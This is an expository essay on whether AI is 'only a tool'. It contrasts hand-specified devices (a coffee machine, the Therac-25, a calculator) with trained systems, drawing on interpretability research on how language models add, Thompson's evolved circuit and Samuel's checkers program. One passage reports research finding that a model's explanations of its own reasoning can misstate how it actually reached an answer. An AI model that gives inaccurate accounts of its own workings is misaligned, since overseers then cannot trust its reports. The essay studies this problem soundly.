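# Ordinary electronic devices, AI systems and the claim that AI is only a tool

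## What it means for a device to do only what people specified

Conventional devices are electronic machines, such as pocket calculators, lift controllers and washing machines, in which every operation follows rules that engineers wrote into a program or built into the wiring. An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a machine that got some or all of its method for turning input into output from training or inference, rather than from rules a person wrote out. European Union law has its own definition. The best-known AI systems are language models, which continue a text and can therefore answer questions and write programs. An AI agent receives a task and chooses a series of actions to take, such as running programs or using websites.

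People often say that AI is only a tool. The effects of a mere tool, such as a knife, depend on its user's choices, so the user is responsible for them, or the maker is if the tool was badly made. If AI fits that description, we can assign blame largely as we already do. Otherwise, there may be responsibility gaps, which are cases of harm where no person seems fairly answerable because nobody controlled or could foresee what the machine did.

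Whether a machine fits the description depends on the answers to four questions:

- Who wrote the procedure, meaning the steps by which the machine gets from an input to a result?
- Who set the objective, meaning what the procedure has to achieve?
- Who could foresee the result?
- Who answers for it?

For most household appliances, the answer to nearly all of these questions is the manufacturer, so people don't usually distinguish between them. But the questions can have different answers, even for a very ordinary machine.

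### A coffee machine with twelve situations

An office coffee machine might have three buttons (espresso, large coffee and hot water), one sensor that detects whether the tank holds enough water, and another that detects whether a cup is under the spout. If people press one button at a time, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible situations. The designer can list all twelve, write a response beside each, and test them on the machine. Three produce a drink and nine a warning light. The designer wrote the procedure, set the objective and foresaw every result on the list. If the machine scalds someone because the factory wired the cup sensor backwards, the manufacturer is responsible.

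The cheapest cup sensor is a lever that the cup pushes back. A waiter doing the same job would look at the cup, recognise it and judge where it stood, but the lever does none of that. Katja Grace's *Automated intelligence is not AI* (2020) collects similar examples. Someone toasting bread over a fire watches it and adjusts, while a toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from the heat for a fixed time. People clean an oven by identifying the dirt and planning how to remove it, while a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. Carving a chocolate rabbit takes knowledge of rabbits, but that knowledge is already built into the shape of a mould. Her juice dispenser works almost like the coffee machine's lever, because a glass can press the button only when it stands where the juice will fall.

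In Grace's explanation of the pattern, people have flexible intelligence to spare and use it on whatever comes up, but once a problem recurs often enough, it becomes worth building an inflexible device that happens to fit it. So a machine can take over work that used to need thought without being AI in any useful sense. Somebody did the thinking beforehand and built the result into the machine, and the procedure is still that person's work.

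### What training does

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the lever with a black-and-white camera of 100 by 100 pixels. Each of the 10,000 pixels can be black or white, so there are 2^10,000 possible pictures. That number has 3,011 digits, so nobody can write a table with a row for each picture.

The designer could still try to write a rule: if more than 800 points in the middle of the picture are dark, there is a cup. A machine with that rule would remain a conventional device. It would also work badly, since white cups exist, and so do shadows and hands. The designer could add exceptions, and exceptions to those, and would probably give up at some point and train the machine instead. In its simplest form, training goes like this:

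1. The designer collects some thousands of pictures of the space under the spout and labels each one "cup" or "no cup".
2. The program attaches a number to each of the 10,000 points. For any picture it adds up the numbers that belong to the dark points. A total above zero counts as "cup". At the start the numbers are arbitrary and so are the answers.
3. The program takes a labelled picture and compares its answer with the label. If it missed a cup, it raises the numbers of the dark points slightly. If it reported a cup that was not there, it lowers them.
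4. It repeats this over all the pictures, many times, until wrong answers become rare.
5. The designer tries the result on pictures that played no part in the adjustment.

Training is the automatic adjustment of a system's internal numbers until its outputs score well on examples or trials. The designer wrote the code that does the adding and adjusting, and chose the pictures and labels, which fix the objective. But nobody wrote the 10,000 numbers that distinguish a cup from a hand. With a sum this simple, an engineer could print the numbers as a picture and see roughly where cups tend to stand. Larger systems feed such sums into further sums through many layers, and looking at their numbers explains very little.

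The change is in who wrote the procedure, and therefore in what anyone can say in advance about the results. The designer may be just as careful as before, and the manufacturer may sell the machine under the same guarantee.

### Foreseeing by case and foreseeing by rule

Conventional devices also meet more situations than anyone can list, so the size of 2^10,000 can't explain all of this. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) described a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. Each took only tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. (In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed a slower multiplier and arrived at 30,000.) The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its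 working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right.

People have good reason to rely on such circuits. Dijkstra argued that engineers who treat a mechanism as a closed box can only test samples, which can reveal errors but cannot prove that none remain. Once they look inside, they can argue from the structure that if certain cases work, all the others must too. The designer of the coffee machine foresaw its behaviour by case, going through each of the twelve situations, while the designer of a multiplier foresees by rule, using one argument to cover 18 quadrillion cases that nobody will check individually.

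Foresight by rule takes work, and Dijkstra thought that most programmers of his day did not do enough of it. He showed why it gets harder as programs grow. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p^N. A program with a thousand parts, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, has only about a 37 per cent chance of being correct. In *The Therac-25* (2017), a review of safety engineering, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that engineers had been able to test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove design errors before anyone used them, so the remaining failures came from wear. The twelve-situation coffee machine can be tested that thoroughly, but most software never could be.

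Neither kind of foresight is possible with the camera. There are too many pictures to check, and inspecting the program does not help much, because it is a long calculation with no accompanying argument to show that the machine never pours without a cup. An engineer can calculate the answer for any one picture, even by hand, but that checks only one more case. Testing does give an error rate. If the machine errs on 20 of 10,000 new pictures, the manufacturer can expect about two errors per thousand, provided that the customer's kitchen looks like the pictures, but nobody can predict which two cases will go wrong. That error rate may be good enough for a coffee machine.

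### Acting with nobody present

Discussions of AI often confuse whether people foresaw what a device would do with whether a person is involved when it acts. A mechanical thermostat switches on the boiler at three in the morning in an empty house. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, possibly decades after the soldier who laid it has died. Both act without anyone's approval, and both follow a simple, fixed rule.

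Writers on military robots distinguish between "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" machines. An article at Just Security, an online forum on law and security, uses "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, such as those of mines, toasters and old thermostats. "Automated" covers more complex machines that follow rules, such as a programmable thermostat. The article also counts self-driving cars as rule-based, which no longer suits cars that rely on trained networks to recognise what is on the road. "Autonomous" sometimes means a machine with self-direction or learning, such as a thermostat that learns, whose behaviour nobody could have predicted directly from its code. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* says that there are no clear boundaries between these degrees of complexity, and it separates them from another use of "autonomy", which concerns only the machine's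 relationship to a human controller.

It is more convenient to use "autonomy" for the degree to which a system operates without a person directing or approving each step. A landmine has a great deal of autonomy in this sense but contains no AI. A language model that drafts a letter for someone to read and sign has very little, although nobody wrote the procedure that produced the letter. We therefore cannot tell from a machine's autonomy whether a person wrote the procedure it follows.

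The landmine also shows that people can know the rule a device follows without foreseeing each case. The soldier who lays it knows that it will explode under enough weight, but not whose. Few people would accept that ignorance as an excuse. A toaster is about as simple as a mine but far less dangerous, which is why the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the machine's task the most important thing to ask about (CNAS, 2015). How much foresight people may reasonably demand depends on what the machine can do to them.

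### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, is the standard example of a conventional device doing harm that nobody had foreseen. It had no trained parts, yet it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment dose is about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

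| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | The patient lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | She died of her cancer in November; the overdose had ruined her hip |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, well below the 1987 dose | She survived with scarring and minor disability |
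| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | He died of complications five months later |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000, measured in a re-enactment | He died three weeks later |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Already terminally ill, he died in April of complications related to the overdose |

The doses are estimates, and they will stay so: clinics that simulated the faults afterwards measured very different amounts.

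The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it sent a current about 100 times greater into a target that turned the electrons into X-rays, and a metal cone behind the target evened out the rays and absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. The danger was that the strong beam could fire with the wrong equipment in place. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left much of that work on the Therac-25 to software. One programmer had written the software over several years, building on code for a still older machine.

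In Tyler in March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor back up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a reading that the patient had received too low a dose. She was used to the machine stopping, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again. AECL's engineers spent a day on the machine, could not reproduce the message, and suggested that the hospital had an electrical fault. An independent firm found none. The machine went back into use on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient, and the same message appeared.

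This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They repeated it until Malfunction 54 came up, and found that the fault depended on typing speed. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

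The cause was a flaw in how the program checked for corrections. When the operator had filled in the screen, the program looked up the beam settings for the chosen mode and began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout, but it checked only while a flag was set, and it cleared the flag after the first of several short waits. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the part of the program that set the beam missed the change. Another part, running at the same time, registered it and turned the table to the electron position. The screen displayed the correction, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays.

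Engineers call this a race condition, which means that the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. They were using the term by 1954. The coffee machine has a race condition too, because someone can take the cup away after the sensor has registered it but before the water arrives. The designer's twelve-row sheet doesn't show this because it doesn't record timing.

The second Yakima overdose came from a different fault. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, the program added one to a counter on each pass through a test, several hundred times in a single set-up. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button just when the counter was at zero.

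Nobody foresaw the Therac-25 accidents, but someone could have, because the flaw was visible to anyone who read the code with the right question in mind. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, a figure for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. The Therac-20 had the same editing fault. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started making mistakes at the keyboard. Its protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt and for years nobody looked into it.

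AECL answered for the machine in fairly conventional ways. Patients or their families sued, and the suits in Marietta and Yakima ended in settlements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective, and AECL had to add hardware safeguards that did not depend on the software. The programmer had left the company in 1986, and in one of the lawsuits none of the AECL employees who testified could say anything about his education or experience. This made little difference to who was responsible, since AECL had sold the machine.

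### A fault, and a result that nobody specified

The Therac-25 shows that conventional devices can do things people did not foresee. It is still consistent with the narrower claim that they follow steps people wrote, and the repairs show why that matters. AECL fixed part of the Tyler problem by moving the instruction that cleared the flag to a later point in the program. For the Yakima problem, it had the program set the counter to a fixed value instead of adding one. In both cases an engineer could identify the line, say what it did and what it should have done, and change it. An FDA reviewer complained that AECL seemed to have hardly any written specifications, but engineers could still judge the code by a basic standard, that a patient prescribed 180 rads should not receive 16,500.

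Suppose the camera mistakes a hand for a cup and the coffee machine pours hot water over it. This is also an error when measured against the objective, but none of the 10,000 numbers is the wrong one, because nobody specified what any of them should be. To fix the error, the engineer adds pictures of hands and trains the system again. Retraining changes many numbers at once and may make some previously correct answers wrong, and the engineer can only check the result by testing another sample.

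Or suppose the machine pours when it should and scores well on every test, but has learned in training to detect a cup by the shadow it casts on the tray under the office lamp. No instruction told the machine to use shadows or ruled them out, so it hasn't departed from any specification of the steps. The manufacturer may find out only when somebody moves the lamp and the machine stops detecting cups.

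Leveson's review contains a serious objection to drawing the line here. She wrote that almost all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, not coding errors; the Therac-25 was unusual in this respect. In the typical accident, then, the program did exactly what its programmers had specified, but they had not foreseen the situation it met and so had not specified the right response. In this respect, ordinary software accidents are more like the scalded hand than the slogan about machines that only follow orders would suggest. But people wrote the conventional program's procedure, so a patient investigator can find where the missing instruction belongs, whereas the trained camera has no such text to examine.

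## How a calculator, a language model and an evolved circuit reach their results

Engineers can't read a trained system's procedure from its program, but they can look for it by experiment, much as biologists study cells. Several groups have done this for language models that add two numbers. Addition is a good test because most people learn one procedure for it at school, and a calculator follows nearly the same one.

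### The calculator

To add 36 and 59, a calculator starts at the right. Six and nine make 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1. Three, five and the carried 1 make 9, and the result is 95.

The rule is the same for longer numbers. In each position, the calculator adds the two digits, a and b, to the carry c that came from the position on the right. If the total is less than 10, it writes the total and carries 0. Otherwise it writes the total minus 10 and carries 1. If s is the digit it writes and d is the carry it passes to the left, then in both cases:

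a + b + c = s + 10d

The total in any one position can't exceed 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. That leaves 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible situations per position, few enough for an engineer to check them all. The engineer can then prove the whole sum correct by multiplying the equation for each position by its place value (1, 10, 100 and so on) and adding the equations together. Each carry leaves one position and enters the next with the same value, so all the carries cancel except the last. The two numbers therefore add up to the digits the calculator wrote, plus the final carry if there is one.

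An eight-digit calculator accepts 10^8 different entries, so there are 10^16 possible pairs to add. As with Dijkstra's multiplier, one argument covers them all. It also shows that the designer must specify what the calculator displays when there is a final carry, as when 99,999,999 plus 1 gives a nine-digit sum that doesn't fit on the eight-digit display.

### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. It learned to add during training, without anyone giving it a rule for addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how it adds.

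A language model of this kind passes text through many layers of neurons, simple units that each turn many numbers into one. A neuron is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. The Anthropic researchers therefore trained a second system, called a "replacement model", to imitate the neurons. It has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 9. For a given question, the researchers traced which active features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer, and discarded the features that made little difference.

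The resulting diagram describes the replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of Haiku, so the researchers treated the diagram as a hypothesis about Haiku. They tested it by suppressing a group of features in Haiku itself, or substituting another group, and checking whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

They also ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, they found two calculations going on side by side:

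- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit part works like an entry in an addition table that many people have also memorised, but the diagram shows no step in which the model carries a 1 from the units to the tens. If these two calculations were the whole mechanism, the estimate would only have to fall between 90 and 100 for the answer to be right, and a worse estimate would make the answer wrong by exactly ten.

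The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where the model had to predict the minute at which a period of about 39 minutes, starting at minute 6, would end. In a list of references, it helped to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and the last digits added are again 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature performs the addition they attributed to it. It also means that the model used arithmetic it had learned in training to date citations, presumably without anyone at Anthropic having planned this.

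The researchers then asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the features behind the 95 in this conversation, they found the same estimate and last-digit table as before. They attribute this mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learned to explain by imitating its training text, where people describe the schoolbook method, while the features that do the adding came from the adjustment of its internal numbers.

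The problem extends beyond this one conversation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a further computation, starting from the answer it has already given, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever led to the answer. Reading more explanations can't show whether it did, because a made-up account and an accurate one may look the same. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations do carry information. Researchers gave them to other models, which had to predict what the first model would do when a question changed slightly. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still badly misleading. One model explained its choice in a dilemma about a car and some pedestrians, then contradicted that explanation when the researchers swapped the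 pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for the same question.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can be trained to describe their own workings more accurately. For now, a model's makers can't learn its procedure just by asking it.

Experiments on a model's internals also have limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they chose to publish successes. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of what was happening. Their replacement model also leaves out the attention layers, which move information from one part of the text to another, and the researchers take those layers' behaviour as given. The addition result supports the claim that Haiku can add by a procedure nobody wrote, but it is weak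 evidence that the procedure always works.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) worked separately from Anthropic and studied three other models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they began with a different question, how the models represent a number. They found that a number such as 36 corresponds to a position on each of four circular dials, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and a position on a straight line, which moves further along as the number gets larger. Together, the circles and the line form a kind of helix.

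With such dials, adding two numbers means turning each dial by both amounts. For 36 and 59 it works out like this:

| Dial repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position after adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The model represents a position a on a dial of length T as two numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle 2πa/T. It could therefore turn the dial from a to a + b using the school trigonometry formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

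To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum such as a + b and stored the model's internal state just after it read a. They then ran the model on a sum with a different first number and replaced its state at that number with their own helix version of a. This shifted the model strongly towards the answer to the original sum, nearly as much as inserting the complete stored state did. In GPT-J, they also found roughly where each stage happens. Attention units, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. Layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

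But they don't know how layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one, which is the most important step, and the trigonometric formula is their guess. They also say the dials may be only one of several methods the models use together. Earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, which they cite, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rough rules rather than a definite algorithm. The dials fit fairly well with what Anthropic found in Haiku, since the dial of ten gives the last digit and the straight line gives the approximate size. But these are different models, and nobody has shown that they use the same procedure.

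In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same repeating patterns in many kinds of system and found them in every one, including older word-processing networks and even a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A pattern that repeats every ten numbers therefore doesn't prove that a model can use it. One type of network, an LSTM, had a stronger pattern than a modern language model trained on the same text, but when the researchers tried to read a number's last digit from it, they did no better than chance. The experiments in which Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the internal state are therefore stronger evidence than the patterns themselves.

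Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, made such changes in Llama-3.1-8B while it answered questions like "what month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does not go six steps round a circle, although other researchers had found that it represents the months as one. When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal state from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

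The model uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in one layer, to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. It often gets the addition right even when its answer is wrong. Feucht and colleagues intervened on questions about months that the model had answered incorrectly, and recovered the correct intermediate sum in 63 per cent of interventions. When asked for "twenty months after October", for example, the model reached 30 but failed to convert it to June.

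People can discover parts of a procedure that nobody wrote, sometimes down to individual neurons, but they do so after the procedure has formed. Even specialists who already knew about the circle of months could easily have guessed wrong about how the procedure worked.

### Thompson's circuit

The third machine has no program. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted an electronic circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he got one without designing it.

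He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections a computer can rewrite. He used only a 10 by 10 corner of its 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and perform a simple logical operation on them. Eighteen bits set each cell's connections and operation, or 1,800 bits for the whole corner, so there were 2^1800 possible circuits, a number with 542 digits.

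A designer would normally give such a circuit a clock to time the tones. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, while the waves they had to tell apart last a tenth of a millisecond or a whole one, and he reports that many people thought it couldn't be done. The search went as follows:

1. A desktop computer produced 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
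2. It loaded one of the strings into the chip, which made the corner into an actual circuit.
3. A tone generator sent the circuit ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An instrument measured the output voltage throughout each burst.
4. The computer gave the circuit a score, which was higher the more the average output for one tone differed from the average output for the other.
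5. After testing all 50 circuits, the computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parent strings, and the higher a string ranked, the more likely it was to become a parent.
6. In making a new string, it combined two parents with a probability of 0.7, taking the first part from one and the rest from the other. It also changed 2.7 bits per string on average. Then it went back to step 2 with the new generation.

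This counts as training, so the circuit is an AI system in the sense used here, although nobody would call it intelligent.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one did little more than copy its input. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson said "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked right on the oscilloscope, and the last occasional errors disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000. It took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent testing the circuits for five seconds each, and he worked on another project in the meantime.

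He had put his effort into designing the objective. In earlier experiments he had scored circuits only by whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a 0, and the experiments had failed because small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to calibrate the score so that circuits that merely connected the input to the output got zero. Otherwise they scored slightly better than nothing, and the search got stuck on them.

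Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every connection that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program froze individual cells at a constant value and left them frozen if the circuit worked as well as before. This left 32 cells that mattered, and some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. Freezing one of these, in the bottom right-hand corner, badly disrupted the circuit even though no neighbouring cell used its result. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, but he did not establish which.

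The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search the chip had been at about 31°C, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly within that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10-kilohertz tone began to drop out for brief moments. On a cool evening he opened the laboratory windows, cooling the chip to 23.5°C, and the output for the 1-kilohertz tone became unsteady.

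The test Thompson described in 1997 was on a different corner of the same chip, although people often tell the story as if the circuit had failed on every other chip. He did expect trouble on other chips, because no two are exactly alike. In the new corner, the best circuit did about 7 per cent worse, but another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the search had restored perfect performance.

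### Didn't people design all of it anyway?

An obvious objection is that people did write these procedures. Engineers designed the chips that run Haiku and wrote both the training program and the program that specifies which numbers the chips multiply. People specified every operation Haiku performs to reach the answer 95, and someone with enough paper and time could do the whole calculation by hand. On this view, a language model is a conventional device that does a great deal of arithmetic.

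The objection is right about the arithmetic. People designed the multiplications inside the model just as much as those in Dijkstra's circuit. But before training, when its internal numbers are still arbitrary, the model runs the same program and performs the same sequence of operations, and it produces nonsense. After training it produces 95. The part that people designed is identical in both cases, so the difference comes from the internal numbers, which nobody chose.

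A calculator's program, like a language model, is stored as numbers in memory. But a programmer chose the program's numbers, knows what each is for, and can use the argument from 200 cases to show that they are correct, even if the chip's designers have never heard of the program. Anthropic has no such argument for Haiku, and its researchers had to experiment on the model to learn how it adds. In its summary of the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the company writes that the model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

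People influence which procedures are likely to emerge. The dials that repeat every ten numbers are there because people write numbers in base ten, and Fu and colleagues found that the type of network, the training text and the method of adjustment all affect whether a model gets a usable version. These choices give a developer real influence, but far less than writing the steps would.

The objection fails at a lower level for Thompson's circuit. The chip's designers intended its cells to process ones and zeros, and they had good reason to keep electrical side effects from interfering. The evolved circuit used the cells as ordinary collections of transistors, with whatever physical behaviour they happened to have. A language model still performs multiplications, but the logical operations that people designed for the chip no longer describe what the circuit's parts are doing.

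### What the makers can promise

The maker of a calculator can promise the right answer for every pair of entries, as long as the hardware is intact. If the calculator shows 94 instead of 95 for 36 + 59, something is broken.

The maker of a language model can make a similar promise in one special case, the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such additions, so the maker can test them all, just as the designer of the coffee machine tested all twelve situations. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for their three models. Pythia got 77.2 per cent of the answers right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent. Llama therefore failed on about 200 sums, which its maker could in principle list. But the list would hold only for one way of asking the question, and it would not extend to eight-digit numbers, for which there are again 10^16 pairs and no argument that covers them.

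*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on long additions and found that all of them did poorly as the numbers grew. In most of the errors, the model either misaligned the numbers, so that it added the wrong digits together, or made a mistake about a carry where the digits add up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of error made up 62.9 per cent of the errors by GPT-5, 87.9 per cent by Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4 per cent by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

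Carries are hard for a language model partly because it writes a number from left to right, while carries travel from right to left. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens produce a carry. The tens add up to 9, so they produce one only if the units do. The units add up to 12, so the answer is 402. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) hypothesizes that models look only one digit ahead, which would not be enough to determine the first digit here. Some evidence also suggests that a model handles carries separately from the rest of the sum. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely independent groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and the information about carries seemed to be somewhere else.

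If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n borderline carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. *AI-rithmetic* found that this formula fits the carry errors reasonably well. If p is 1 per cent, the model would get a sum with 20 borderline carries right about 82 per cent of the time. Dijkstra gave a similar formula for a program with many parts, but his remedy was to prove the parts correct, and nobody knows how to do that for a language model.

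A maker also cannot rely on intuition to predict which sums a model will get wrong. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of a model on several types of addition. The models got 96.8 to 100 per cent of sums right when a carry ran through every digit, although these sums look the hardest to most people. They did worst, at 65.6 to 73.8 per cent, on sums whose digits look as if they will produce a long chain of carries but do not.

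A maker can avoid much of this by having the language model pass the numbers to a calculator program. The calculator's guarantee then covers the addition, but not the model's decision to add or its choice of numbers.

Thompson had tested his circuit on only one corner of one chip, over a range of ten degrees, so he could vouch for it only in those conditions. To find a circuit that would work more widely, he proposed repeating the search on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring each circuit on its performance across all of them. He hoped the resulting circuit would work on any chip of that type, but he did not promise it, because no test could include every combination of conditions.

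## The checkers program that beat its author, and the dispute of 1960

Anthropic's engineers can add without Haiku, and an electronics designer with a clock can tell two tones apart without Thompson's circuit. But in the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that became better than he was at checkers (draughts in Britain). He completed the first version that could learn in 1955 and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. In 1960 the program became the main example in an argument in the journal *Science* about whether a machine can produce anything that people have not put into it.

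### Looking ahead and keeping score

Checkers has simple rules, but in the 1950s nobody knew a method that guaranteed a win or a draw. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimated that exploring every possible line of play would involve about 10^40 choices of moves. A computer that made three choices every billionth of a second would need 10^21 centuries. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead and estimated which side was doing better:

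1. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. It usually went at least three moves deep, counting each side's moves separately. It went deeper when a capture was pending, but never beyond 20.
2. It gave a score to each position at the end of these lines.
3. It worked backwards from those scores. At its own turns it assumed the move with the highest score, and at the opponent's turns the move with the lowest, since no opponent would help it to a good position.
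4. It played the move that came out best, usually within about 30 seconds.

The score was a weighted sum. If f1 to f16 are features of the board, such as how freely the pieces can move or who controls the centre, and w1 to w16 are their weights, then:

score = w1f1 + w2f2 + … + w16f16

Samuel drew up a list of 38 features, each of which measured the machine's standing minus the opponent's. The program used 16 of them at a time. He added a separate term for being ahead in pieces, which the program could not alter.

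He had no list of correct scores to train the program on, so he used the look-ahead. A score that takes the next few moves into account is usually more reliable than one read straight off the board, even when both use the same weights. The program saved the score of the position it had reached, and on its next turn compared it with the score it found by looking ahead:

delta = score found by looking ahead − score saved a move earlier

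A positive delta suggested that the position had been better than its score, so the features that had counted in the machine's favour should have had more weight and those that had counted against it less. A negative delta suggested the reverse.

### How learned weights change a move

Suppose there are only two features, mobility and control of the centre, and both start with a weight of 2. The machine has to choose between moves A and B, which leave the two sides with equal pieces.

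| Move | Mobility | Centre | Score with weights 2 and 2 | Score with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| B | −1 | +2 | −2 + 4 = 2 | −1 + 8 = 7 |

With equal weights the machine plays A and saves the score of 4. On its next turn it looks ahead and finds that its extra mobility will soon disappear while its centre stays weak. The position it now expects has a mobility of 0 and a centre of −1, so the score is −2 and delta is −2 − 4 = −6. The machine therefore lowers the weight of mobility, which had counted in favour of the position, and raises the weight of the centre, which had counted against it. A single comparison changes the weights only a little, but suppose that after many of them mobility has a weight of 1 and the centre a weight of 4. Given the same choice, the machine now plays B. It reached these weights by following Samuel's rule for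 adjusting them, without anyone choosing the values.

The actual rule was more cautious. For each feature the program kept a number C, between −1 and 1, that recorded how reliably the sign of the feature's contribution had matched the sign of delta. After each comparison it set

new C = old C + (s − old C)/N

where s is 1 if the signs matched and −1 if they did not. N started at 16 and rose with experience to at most 256, so a new feature's first match moved its C only from 0 to 1/16. The feature with the largest C got the maximum weight, and the others got that weight divided by some power of two. If C became negative, the program reversed the feature's sign. A feature that came last too often went to the bottom of the reserve list, and another took its place.

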